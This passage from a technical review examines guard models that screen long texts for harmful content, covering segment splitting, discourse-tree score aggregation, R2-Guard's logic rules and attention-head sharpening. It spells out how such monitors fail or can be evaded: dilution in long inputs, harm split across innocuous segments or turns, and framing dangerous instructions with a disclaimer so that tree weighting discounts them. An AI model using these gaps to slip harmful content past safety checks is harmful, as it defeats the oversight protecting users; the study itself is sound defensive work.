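Correlated errors are only part of the reason. Each harmless text combines one passage from a safety benchmark, which may well sound suspicious, with filler from Wikipedia. Additional segments contain only filler, which is much less likely than the passage to cause a false alarm. Averaging over six guard models also flattens the curve, because the models prone to false alarms soon flag nearly everything and can't get much worse.

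Even with filler that guard models had screened in advance, the false positive rate reached 75%, which is useless in practice.

### Accuracy by segment length

Chen and colleagues also compared the four segment lengths with no splitting. The table gives the unsafe F1 on SafetyNIAH, averaged over the same six guard models, and the false positive rate for the longest texts. The false positive rate without splitting is the average of the six models' separate results.

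| Segment length | F1 at 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positive rate at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 40.2 | 16% |
| 64 words | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 75% |
| 128 words | 81.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 58% |
| 256 words | 81.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 45% |
| 512 words | 81.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 35% |

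Splitting doesn't help with the shortest texts, but it raises F1 by 4 to 6 points on texts of 1,024 words and by 36 to 38 points on texts of 32,768 words. A 256-word text fits in a single segment of 256 or 512 words, so these settings should score the same as no splitting. They score a point lower, and the paper doesn't explain why, but differences of about a point are probably not meaningful.

For texts of 32,768 words, the F1 scores of the four segment lengths are within about 2 points of each other, but the false positive rates range from 35% to 75%. F1 barely reflects this difference because 58% of the SafetyNIAH texts are unsafe. A guard model that flagged every text would have an F1 of 73.3, close to the 76.1 for 64-word segments. The averages imply that, at this text length, 64-word segments catch roughly 95% of the unsafe texts and 512-word segments roughly 79%, compared with 29%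 without splitting.

The longer segments look like the better choice for most operators, but even a false positive rate of 35% would be a serious problem where harmful texts are rare. If 1% of long texts were unsafe, only about one in 45 flagged texts would actually be unsafe.

Chen and colleagues get better results by choosing the segment length separately for each guard model, text length and task, and by keeping any "unsafe" verdict on the unsplit text. As texts grow from 256 to 32,768 words, F1 falls from 85.0 to 79.4 with this method and from 82.7 to 40.2 without splitting. Across five test sets, the average score of the six guard models rises by 21.8 points, from 61.8 to 83.6. Most of this comes from splitting itself, since using one fixed setting throughout gains 20.4 points.

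The 21.8-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit. Two of the five test sets contain only attacks, so they are scored on unsafe recall, which false alarms can't lower. On SafetyNIAH, which also has harmless texts, splitting with routing raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%.

### Segments that need their context

A segment can look harmful only because its context is missing. A threat may be a line from a novel, and a racist sentence may be a quotation that the next paragraph condemns. Missing context can also make a harmful segment look harmless. For example, whether "Yes, that amount is enough" is dangerous depends on the question it answers.

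The best evidence on incomplete text comes from streaming moderation. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four classifiers on complete responses. They then tested each classifier on complete responses and on responses revealed one token at a time, with a new judgement after each token. In the second test, a response counted as harmful once the classifier had given a set number of harmful judgements. The researchers chose this number, between 1 and 10, using separate data.

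| Classifier | Safe recall, complete | Safe recall, growing | Unsafe recall, complete | Unsafe recall, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT 0.4B | 96.9% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96.8% | 87.6% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98.2% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

All four classifiers raised more false alarms on growing responses. The largest did worst, with a false positive rate of 37%, up from 7%. Its recall on unsafe responses rose by 6 points, but its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses) fell from 92.8 to 78.6.

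The study doesn't separate two causes here. First, the classifiers were trained on complete responses, and the beginning of a response is often ambiguous. An opening that explains what a chemical synthesis requires, for example, can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. Second, the classifiers judged each response many times, which creates more opportunities for a false alarm, just as splitting does.

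A segment from the middle of a text lacks what comes before it as well as what comes after, whereas a growing response lacks only what comes after. But a 512-word segment is much more complete than the first ten words of an answer. The study shows that a guard model's accuracy on complete texts may not carry over to parts of them, but its numbers can't be used to predict how much accuracy will be lost on segments.

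Li and colleagues solved the problem by training their own 7-billion-parameter model on labels for individual tokens. It reached a macro F1 of 97.5 on growing responses. An operator who can't retrain has to give the guard model better segments instead.

One improvement is to split the text at the ends of sentences. *SentGuard* (2026), a streaming guard model, runs its checks at sentence boundaries because they are natural points to judge a text, while checks after every token often fall on unfinished sentences. An operator can similarly fill each segment with whole sentences up to a maximum length. This keeps sentences intact, but each segment still lacks the wider context. Methods that use the structure of the text also take account of how the segments relate to one another.

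When checking a response, the operator can also put the user's question in front of every segment. Chunked detection, as Chen and colleagues define it, splits the question and response as one text, so later segments would lack the question. Repeating the question makes each call longer and is risky because some guard models judge the question and largely ignore the response.

*HaloGuard 2.0* tested for this with 332 pairs of responses, each containing a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. After its first round of training, the guard model flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of the pairs and both responses in 45.8%. A guard model like this could flag every segment of a harmless answer to a suspicious question. An operator can check for the problem by running the guard model on safe answers to harmful-sounding questions.

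### Harm spread over several segments

Sometimes the segments of a text are harmful only in combination. Someone may break a harmful request into questions that each look ordinary, or move a conversation toward a harmful goal in small steps.

If the guard model judges each segment separately, no aggregation rule can distinguish a harmful text whose segments all look ordinary from a harmless text whose segments get the same scores. Every rule in the table above gives both texts the same verdict, so lowering the threshold to flag the harmful text would also flag the harmless one.

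Overlapping windows help only if the relevant parts are close enough to fit in one window. *HaloGuard 1.0* says its sliding window catches attacks that spread a request across the input so that each region looks safe. But the guard model judges each window independently, so this can't be true when the parts are further apart than the length of a window.

An operator can run the guard model on the whole text as well as on the segments, and flag the text if either check flags it. The routed version of chunked detection works this way. The guard model then processes all the parts together, although in a long text dilution may keep it from detecting them.

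A detector trained for the purpose can do much better. The model in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) also starts by processing the parts separately, turning each message of a conversation into a numerical summary. A second module compares the summaries, can look back at individual words in any message, and then gives one verdict on the whole conversation. Because this module receives much more than a score for each message, it can learn patterns such as gradual escalation.

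Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model they used for comparison, caught 78.3% with a false positive rate of 5.8%.

In another comparison, access to the whole conversation was not sufficient for good detection. Llama 3.3 70B, also a general model, caught 36.2% when it saw only the last four messages. When it examined the full conversation from three angles, it caught 37.0% by majority vote and 47.1% when one positive answer was enough.

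A more informative test kept the trained model's first stage but replaced the second module with a plain average of the message summaries, followed by a simple classifier. Recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Comparing the messages with one another therefore added about 16 points of recall, but the model needed close to 100,000 labelled conversations to learn this.

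## Using the structure of the text to combine scores

A discourse parser is a program that identifies how the parts of a text relate, for example that one paragraph gives evidence for another. An operator can use one without training a new detector.

This information could restore some of the context that splitting removes. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also point out that judging a long text one sentence at a time loses context.

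### Rhetorical Structure Theory

Many discourse parsers follow Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s. RST describes a text as a tree whose leaves are elementary discourse units, usually clauses or sentences. About 25 relations, such as Evidence, Background and Condition, join neighbouring units into spans and neighbouring spans into larger ones, until one tree covers the whole text.

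In most relations, one part, the nucleus, is central, and the other, the satellite, supports it. Some relations, such as Contrast, have two or more nuclei of equal weight. In *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure*, a manual for drawing these trees by hand, Stede, Taboada and Das (2017) suggest checking that the most central units, read in order, form a summary of the text.

Here is an invented text of four sentences:

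1. The leaflet appeared in the town in 1931.
2. It told readers that "these families are criminals and must be driven out."
3. But the families had done nothing wrong.
4. The court records for those years do not contain a single charge against them.

A reader might analyse it like this:

| Span | Relation | Nucleus | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Background | 2 | 1 |
| 3–4 | Evidence | 3 | 4 |
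| 1–4 | Antithesis | 3–4 | 1–2 |

Sentence 3 is the most central because the path from it to the top of the tree passes only through nuclei. Davis (1999), in *a summary of Mann and Thompson's RST relations*, defines Evidence by its effect on readers. They may doubt the nucleus, but they believe the satellite, which makes them believe the nucleus more. In Antithesis, the two parts are incompatible and the writer sides with the nucleus, so the tree shows that the writer rejects the leaflet.

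Antithesis is easy to confuse with Concession, in which the writer accepts the satellite as true but gives more weight to the nucleus. "These families are criminals, but the town should leave them alone" is a Concession, and its writer endorses the insult. Writers often signal either relation with "but", and the insult is the satellite in both texts, so a method that only distinguishes nucleus from satellite would treat the two texts alike.

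Annotation schemes also differ in how they treat quotations. Stede and colleagues keep a quotation and its reporting clause in one unit, so a guard model scoring sentence 2 would receive the words "It told readers that" along with the quotation. The RST Discourse Treebank, the main English collection of hand-drawn trees, splits them into two units and makes the reported words the nucleus. A parser trained on it could give the guard model the quotation without its reporting clause.

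### From a discourse tree to a verdict

Zhang and Wan designed RST-Guarder to improve guard models on long texts, especially long responses. An RST parser first builds a tree of the relations among the text's segments. An existing guard model then gives each segment a harm score. RST-Guarder combines these scores level by level through the tree, using "hierarchical probabilistic inference", to produce one result for the whole text.

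Zhang and Wan tested it on several benchmarks with a range of widely used guard models. They report that it consistently improved detection of harmful content in long texts and significantly reduced false positives. Their abstract doesn't include the size of either effect.

It also doesn't state the baseline for the drop in false positives, which affects how impressive the result is. Chunked detection produces so many false positives on long texts that almost any discount on isolated segments would reduce them. Producing fewer than the guard model does on the unsplit text would be harder, since guard models already pass most long harmless texts.

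Probabilistic inference on a tree can take many forms. The following rule is a simple illustration and is not Zhang and Wan's formula. If a span has a nucleus with score $s_N$ and a satellite with score $s_S$, its combined score is

$$s = 1 - (1 - s_N)(1 - w\,s_S)$$

This is the noisy-OR rule with a discount on the satellite. The weight $w$ is the probability that harm in the satellite makes the whole span harmful. Suppose $w$ is 0.1 for Antithesis, because the writer rejects the satellite, and 0.5 for other relations with a satellite. A guard model gives the four sentences about the leaflet scores of 0.03, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.04.

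| Span | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (Background) | 1 − (1 − 0.90)(1 − 0.5 × 0.03) | 0.90 |
| 3–4 (Evidence) | 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.5 × 0.04) | 0.12 |
| 1–4 (Antithesis) | 1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.1 × 0.90) | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, taking the maximum flags the text because of the quotation, while the tree rule passes it with a score of 0.20.

The mean of the four scores is 0.27, so averaging would pass it too. But averaging ignores how the sentences relate. Suppose sentences 3 and 4 defended the leaflet, as Evidence for sentence 2, and the guard model still gave the same four scores. The mean would still be 0.27, but the tree rule would give 0.91. So the tree rule can distinguish two texts that no rule based on the scores alone could.

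Like plain noisy-OR, the rule needs well-calibrated scores and doesn't help when someone breaks a harmful request into parts that all look harmless.

### When the harmful part is a satellite

The same discount can hide real harm. For example, a long article on the history of pesticides might contain working instructions for making a poison. Suppose the guard model scores the instructions 0.95 and everything else 0.05. If the parser attaches the instructions to their section as an Elaboration, a relation for added detail, the section's score is 0.50. If the section is itself an Elaboration of the main article, the final score is 0.29 and the text passes. Using the maximum score, 0.95, would have flagged it.

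The problem gets worse with depth. A passage separated from the top of the tree by five satellite links, each with a weight of 0.5, keeps only about 3% of its weight. Longer texts have deeper trees, so a careless choice of weights would bring back the dilution that splitting was meant to remove.

RST describes what a writer is trying to do, which matters more for some harms than for others. Whether an insult is acceptable depends largely on whether the writer endorses it, but instructions for making a poison are just as usable if the writer calls them a minor detail or condemns them in the next sentence. An attacker could ask the main model to describe a dangerous procedure as something no responsible person would do, and then add a warning. If the parser labels the relation between the two as Antithesis, a procedure scored 0.95 and a warning scored 0.05 combine to 0.14.

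An operator could limit the damage by applying the discount only to categories such as hate speech and harassment, and taking the maximum score for instructions. This requires a guard model that reports the category of harm as well as a score.

Inserted passages are also a problem. An RST tree has to cover the whole text, so the parser must attach a harmful passage somewhere even if it is unrelated to the text around it. In a long harmless document, the passage could easily end up as a satellite.

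### How accurate discourse parsers are

The tree rule depends on an accurate tree. Chistova (2025, *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser*) trained one parser, UniRST, on 18 treebanks (collections of hand-drawn trees) in 11 languages. It beat the best parser trained on a single treebank in 16 of the 18 cases, with the largest gains on small treebanks.

The table gives the parser's F1 scores for a selection of test sets. The parser received plain text and had to find the units itself. From left to right, the columns give scores for unit boundaries, correct spans, spans with nucleus and satellite also correct, and spans with the relation also correct.

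| Test set | Units | Spans | + nucleus/satellite | + relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, RST Discourse Treebank (news) | 97.8 | 75.6 | 65.1 | 53.5 |
| English, GUM (mixed genres) | 95.2 | 66.7 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Russian, RRG | 96.5 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 44.1 |
| Chinese, GCDT | 92.1 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 42.7 |
| Persian | 94.6 | 61.7 | 50.2 | 40.5 |
| Basque | 92.0 | 62.8 | 47.4 | 35.3 |
| German | 96.5 | 66.3 | 45.5 | 31.1 |
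| Czech | 94.2 | 57.9 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| English, STS | 91.0 | 40.4 | 30.7 | 18.8 |

The parser finds units reliably but makes many mistakes in the tree above them. Even on English news, about a third of the spans have the wrong boundaries or the wrong nucleus, and nearly half are wrong when the relation label must also be correct. Distinguishing Antithesis from Concession depends on that label. Chistova suspects that the very low scores on STS come from inconsistent annotation.

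Some of these errors may be differences in interpretation. Stede and colleagues note that different readers can produce different but equally legitimate trees for the same text. But a guard model's verdict would still depend on which tree the parser produced.

A single parser error can change the verdict if it lies on the path from the suspicious segment to the top of the tree. If the parser swaps nucleus and satellite at the top of the leaflet example, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.90 and the harmless text gets flagged. Swapping them in the Evidence relation between sentences 3 and 4 changes the score very little. Parsers have the least training data for the top of the tree. Chistova says that the larger treebanks have enough data for finding units and labelling local relations, but too little for learning the global structure of documents.

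Length makes this worse. The average document in each of the 18 treebanks is at most about 1,300 tokens long, so discourse parsers, like guard models, learn mostly from short texts. These results don't show how well a parser handles a text of 32,768 words.

Parsers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. A parser trained only on the RST Discourse Treebank scored 74.9 for spans on that treebank's test set but averaged 40.2 over all 18 treebanks, though most of those are in other languages. Chistova tested UniRST on GENTLE, an English test set of eight genres absent from the training data, including medical notes, mathematical proofs, poetry and threat letters. UniRST scored 57.4 for spans and 46.0 when the nucleus and satellite labels also had to be correct, about 9 points below its scores on GUM, which uses the same annotation scheme. A guard model should catch threat letters, but these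 averages don't show how well the parser handled them.

UniRST's training data also leaves out many languages in which people use chatbots. It covers Czech, German, English, Basque, Persian, French, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. An operator with traffic in Arabic, Hindi or Korean would be using the parser on a language missing from that data.

The segments are also small. An elementary unit in the RST Discourse Treebank averages about nine tokens, so a text of 32,768 words would have roughly 3,500 units. Scoring each one would take thousands of guard-model calls on fragments that are often too short to judge. A practical system would have to score larger spans, such as paragraphs, and use only the upper part of the tree, where the parser is least reliable.

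### Lists, code and chat

Much of the text a guard model checks isn't connected prose. Stede and colleagues require every discourse unit to contain a verb, which rules out most shopping lists, tables and lists of ingredients. Even a list of full sentences has little structure, because its items usually have equal weight. With no satellites, the tree rule above becomes plain noisy-OR, which tends to flag long harmless texts.

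The structure of source code comes from function calls and variables. A parser trained on prose may still produce a tree for code, but the operator has no reason to trust that tree.

Chat is harder still, because Stede and colleagues describe an RST analysis as a reader's reconstruction of the author's plan, and a chat has two authors, who may want opposite things. If a user asks for help with a bomb and the assistant refuses, a parser might treat the request as a rejected satellite of the refusal. That is a reasonable basis for judging the response, but clearing the prompt because of it would be a mistake. Parsing each message separately avoids this but loses the relations between messages.

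An operator could therefore use the tree only for prose and ordinary splitting for everything else. The operator would also need a way to recognise prose, since users often mix it with code and lists in the same message.

### What fact-checking suggests about the weights

*Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) measures how much discourse structure can help with a related task, detecting when a summary of a long document contradicts it. Existing methods score each sentence of the summary from 0 to 1 for how well the document supports it, then take the mean or the minimum. With guard models, too, scores for parts of a text have to be combined into a verdict on the whole.

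Zhong and Litman first checked where the errors are. They parsed 293 summaries with 3,138 labelled sentences and found that inconsistent sentences tended to be less central in the discourse tree and to contain more units. Their method, StructScore, uses both findings. If $s_i$ is the support score of sentence $i$, $x_i$ its centrality, $\bar{x}$ the average centrality in the summary, $h_i$ the height of the sentence's own subtree and $\alpha$ a setting they fixed at 1, the new score is

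$$s_i^* = \left(s_i^{\,1 + (\bar{x} - x_i)}\right)^{1 + \alpha h_i}$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a larger exponent lowers them. For example, a score of 0.80 drops to 0.42 for a sentence whose centrality is 0.3 below average and whose subtree has a height of 2.

StructScore therefore treats less central sentences with more suspicion, whereas the rule in the leaflet example uses the same kind of tree but treats satellites with less. Zhong and Litman could justify their choice by looking at where labelled errors occurred. For guard models, the right weights depend on where harmful passages tend to be in the tree and how often writers quote them to reject them, so an operator who picks the weights by intuition is guessing about both.

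Zhong and Litman also used discourse trees to split the source document into the pieces their system checks each summary sentence against. They cut the source where the top of its tree divides, instead of at a fixed length, and then cut any pieces that were still too long. The table shows the results for MiniCheck, one of their base models, as AUC × 100, so 50 is chance.

| Method | News (several articles) | Meetings | Government reports | Scientific articles | Chemistry papers | Average |
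|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.7 | 60.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| New weights | 56.8 | 60.4 | 84.8 | 79.4 | 60.1 | 68.3 |
| Cuts along the tree | 44.8 | 61.1 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| Both | 38.5 | 60.7 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 63.1 | 67.3 |

The new weights made little difference, with gains of at most 1.5 points. Cutting along the tree raised scores by about 4 to 7 points on reports and papers but lowered them by 13 points on news. On a separate set of legal summaries, using a different base model, AlignScore, the new weights raised the score from 73.5 to 76.6, while cutting along the tree lowered it to 59.4. With MiniCheck, the same cuts raised the score from 61.1 to 69.0. So the benefit depends on both the texts and the model.

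The loss on news is relevant to guard models. Each news source consists of several articles joined together, and the parser failed on these sources until Zhong and Litman separated the articles. SafetyNIAH's long texts also combine unrelated material, as do prompts into which a user has pasted several documents.

These results suggest that an operator might gain more by using a discourse tree to choose where to split a text than by using it to weight the scores. But Zhong and Litman changed where they split the source and left the summary's sentences intact, so they didn't test this on the text being judged. They also didn't use relation types, so it's still unclear whether knowing that a passage is an Antithesis would help.

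### Using relations between harm categories

Relations between kinds of harm can also help to combine scores. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses existing guard models to score a text for each harm category, such as self-harm or violence, and for whether it is unsafe overall. It then combines these scores using 52 logical rules. Of these, 35 are direct rules that link a category to the overall verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and 17 are indirect rules that link categories to each other, such as "intent to self-harm implies self-harm".

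The rules are soft, so a combination that breaks one is less likely but still possible. R2-Guard considers every way of answering yes or no to all $n$ questions (one for each category, plus "unsafe"). Kang and Li call each combination of answers a possible world $\mu$. If $p_i$ is the score for question $i$, $\mu_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_j$ is the weight of rule $R_j$, the world gets the value

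$$F(\mu) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \times \exp\Big(\sum_{j\,:\,\mu \text{ satisfies } R_j} w_j\Big)$$

The first factor measures how well the world fits the guard models' scores, and the second increases with each rule the world satisfies. The final harm score is the total value of the worlds in which the text is unsafe, divided by the total for all worlds. This kind of model is called a Markov logic network.

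Suppose the only category is self-harm, with a score of 0.45, and the overall score is 0.48. The only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2, so satisfying it multiplies a world's value by $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the scores | Obeys the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286 | Yes | 2.11 |
| No | Yes | 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.264 | Yes | 1.95 |
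| Yes | No | 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.234 | No | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216 | Yes | 1.60 |

The two unsafe worlds make up 3.55 of the total 5.89, so the harm score rises from 0.48 to 0.60. In an example from Kang and Li with more categories and rules, it rises from 0.48 to 0.63.

The number of worlds doubles with each added category, so a second version of R2-Guard groups related categories and reasons about one group at a time, using a probabilistic circuit. It was about as accurate as the first version, and its reasoning took 6% of the time. With Llama Guard as one of the underlying models, each text took 1.34 seconds before the reasoning step, which added 0.01 seconds. Most of the computation goes into running several guard models to get the category scores.

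### Simulated scores or labelled samples

There are two ways to set the rule weights. In the one Kang and Li call real learning, they run the guard models on labelled texts and fit the weights so that the final scores match the labels.

Pseudo-learning needs no texts. Kang and Li draw random category scores and discard combinations that make no sense, such as a high score for self-harm instructions with a low one for self-harm. They label a combination unsafe if any category scores above 0.5, then fit the weights to these labels. On the two datasets where they compared the methods, real learning did best, and pseudo-learning did better than setting every weight to 1.

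An operator may not need either method. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, setting every weight to 10 gave an AUPRC of 0.931, compared with 0.927 for pseudo-learning. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.) Even with fixed weights, someone has to write the rules, and the guard models have to supply scores for the categories in them.

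### What the rules add

Across six test sets, R2-Guard averaged an AUPRC of 0.882. Taking the maximum of the category scores from the same guard models gave 0.833. Adding only the direct rules raised this to 0.841, so most of the gain came from combining them with the relations between categories.

The largest gain, from 0.642 to about 0.78, was on TwinSafety, a test set that Kang and Li built from pairs of similar safe and unsafe texts. For example, one safe text states that it is illegal for children to take drugs, and its unsafe twin adds that adults can do so because they control themselves well. But much of the gain only makes up for a poor baseline, since Aegis, one of the underlying guard models, scored 0.773 by itself.

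The benefit also varied with the guard model. When Kang and Li applied the rules to a single model's scores, AUPRC rose from 0.870 to 0.907 for OpenAI's moderation service and from 0.789 to 0.829 for Llama Guard, but only from 0.778 to 0.788 for Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google.

R2-Guard looks even better against some jailbreaks. Kang and Li tested it on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, with a threshold of 0.5. R2-Guard flagged an average of 99% of prompts when several versions of one attack added adversarial text or another attack, AutoDAN, rewrote them, compared with 75% for taking the maximum. It flagged only 58% and about 37% under two attacks that use a language model to reword the prompt. Kang and Li note that this rewording can make a prompt less harmful, for instance by turning a gun into a water gun.

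However, AdvBench contains no safe prompts, so results on it don't show how often R2-Guard flags harmless text. A world can break a direct rule only if the text is safe in that world, and the indirect rules affect safe and unsafe worlds equally. With positive weights, the rules can therefore only raise the overall score that R2-Guard starts from. This should increase detections at a fixed threshold, but some harmless texts will cross it too. The AUPRC results are better evidence because raising every score without changing the order of the scores would not improve AUPRC.

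R2-Guard is risky to combine with chunked detection on long texts. Applying its rules to every segment would raise segment scores, and if the threshold stayed the same, this would add to the false alarms that splitting already causes.

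## Adjusting or reading the model's internal states

An operator who runs a guard model on their own hardware can also change its computation. LongGuard's second method, attention-head sharpening, counters dilution by concentrating selected heads' attention on fewer tokens. Other methods leave the computation unchanged and classify a text from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer.

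### Attention as a weighted average

An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens up to and including the current one. It turns the current token into a query vector $q$, and each token $j$ in that range into a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The score of token $j$ is the dot product of $q$ and $k_j$, scaled by the vectors' length $d_k$. The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by $a_j$, the softmax of the scores:

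$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(e_i/\tau)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens get more of the weight.

Suppose a text has 99 filler tokens and one harmful token with a score of 2. The second column below gives the harmful token's weight if every filler token scores 0. The last two columns show what happens if one filler token scores 3 instead.

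| Temperature | Harmful token, all filler at 0 | Harmful token, one filler token at 3 | That filler token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 3% | 96% |

If the harmful tokens have the highest scores, sharpening can undo the effect of length. In the earlier example of 100 harmful tokens with a gap of 2, their share of attention fell from 83% to 2% as the text grew to 32,768 tokens. A temperature of about 0.27 would widen the gap to 7.3 and bring the share back to 83%. But if a filler token scores higher than the harmful ones, sharpening moves attention to the filler token.

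*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows on small networks that lowering the attention temperature corrects some errors but not others. Six attention layers, trained to find matching cards on a table of 8, got 72.0% of cases right on tables of 364. Multiplying their scores by 8, equivalent to a temperature of 1/8, raised this to 99.7%. In another task, the networks had to pick the item with the highest priority. Their scores contained errors that made no difference among 16 items but decided the answer among thousands, and a lower temperature can't correct a wrong ranking. Long texts may have the same problem, since each added filler token increases the chance that one will outscore the harmful passage.

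Sharpening a trained model's attention can also do very little. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) lowered the temperature of a one-head network at inference time, depending on how spread out its attention was. Accuracy at finding the largest of 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%. The same adjustment did not work well on Gemma 2B, a language model, because the numbers in its tasks often spanned several tokens and the adjustment was designed to put all the attention on one. Harmful passages also span many tokens, so a very low temperature could make a head attend to only one word.

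### Choosing the heads

Chen and colleagues sharpen only the heads that attend much more to harmful passages than to filler. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they divide the attention per token of the passage by the attention per token of the filler:

$$\sigma^{(l,h)} = \frac{A_{\text{passage}}^{(l,h)} / |\text{passage}|}{A_{\text{filler}}^{(l,h)} / |\text{filler}|}$$

Here $A$ is the total attention that the last token of the input gives to each part, and the bars stand for the number of tokens. If a head gives 10% of its attention to a passage of 100 tokens and 40% to 4,000 tokens of filler, its selectivity $\sigma$ is 10.

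A head is only useful if it stays selective as texts get longer. Chen and colleagues therefore rank all $H$ heads by selectivity at each of their eight text lengths and compute a stability score from the ranks $r_L$:

$$S(l,h) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{L}\left(1 - \frac{r_L(l,h)}{H}\right)$$

Llama Guard 3 has 1,024 heads. A head that ranks 10th at every length has a stability score of 0.99, while one that ranks 1st at four lengths and 600th at the other four has a score of 0.71. The heads with the highest scores are mostly in the middle and later layers, 40% to 70% of the way through the model.

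Chen and colleagues then sharpen the top 1%, 5% or 10% of heads with a temperature between 0.1 and 0.7, and leave the others unchanged. For a selected head, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ becomes

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This is equivalent to dividing the head's query vectors by $\tau$, so an operator doesn't need to rewrite the softmax.

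Chen and colleagues argue that sharpening works because dilution lowers the total attention on the passage but not its advantage over filler. But selectivity compares averages, which can hide a single high-scoring filler token. In the example above with a filler token at 3, the head's selectivity is about 6 at a temperature of 1, yet lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduces attention on the harmful token.

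The selectivity formula also leaves out attention to the fixed wording of the prompt. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever it is. Chen and colleagues expect their selection to exclude these heads because they barely attend to the passage, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A head that gives 98% of its attention to the first token, 1% to a 100-token passage and 1% to 4,000 tokens of filler has a selectivity of 40, and sharpening it would probably send even more attention to the first token.

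Choosing the heads takes labelled synthetic texts, and both measuring and changing their attention require access to the model's weights.

### Do the selected heads affect the verdict?

When Chen and colleagues multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage, in the test described earlier, they did so in the top 5% of these heads. If a head gives the passage a share $A$ of its attention, a multiplier of $\alpha$ raises it to

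$$A' = \frac{\alpha A}{\alpha A + (1 - A)}$$

Multipliers of 2, 4 and 8 raise a 5% share to 10%, 17% and 30%. On unsafe texts of 8,192 words or more, they raised average recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Applying the same multipliers to an equal number of random heads lowered average recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The steady increase supports the choice of heads, but this test directs attention to a passage whose position is already known. Sharpening has to rely on the head's own scores, and it changes attention for every token, not just the last one.

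Similar heads exist in general language models. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies heads in a version of Llama 2 that retrieve facts from long texts. Disabling them sharply reduced the model's ability to find a hidden sentence, while disabling other heads at random had no effect. Models fine-tuned from the same base used the same heads.

Chen and colleagues compared six guard models with their base models and concluded that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing heads. On texts of 32,768 words, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage had a share of all attention to it that was 8 to 20 percentage points higher in the guard models than in the base models. In Llama Guard 3, these heads gave the passage an average of 9.4% of their attention, compared with 1.8% for the top heads in its base model.

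It is less clear that these heads are the same in a guard model and its base. The rankings of all heads in each pair of models correlated at 0.75 to 0.96, but the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads two sets share by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined, was only 0.09 to 0.47. If the sets are the top 5% of heads in each model, a guard model and its base shared between 17% and 63% of them.

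The heads may also respond to any passage that stands out from its surroundings, harmful or not. Chen and colleagues measured selectivity only on unsafe texts, so their results can't rule this out. If they do, sharpening would also draw attention to harmless passages that stand out.

### What sharpening achieves

Attention-head sharpening raised the six guard models' average score by 12.6 points, from 61.8 to 74.3, on the same five test sets where chunked detection raised it by 21.8 points. Both methods used the same routing, which keeps any "unsafe" verdict from the unmodified model. The gains differed greatly between guard models.

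The results for different settings fit the idea that sharpening depends on the heads ranking tokens correctly. The table gives the average unsafe F1 on 4,096-word texts, where the unmodified guard models score 59.8.

| Share of heads sharpened | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| 5% | 70.5 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| 10% | 72.3 | 74.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 |

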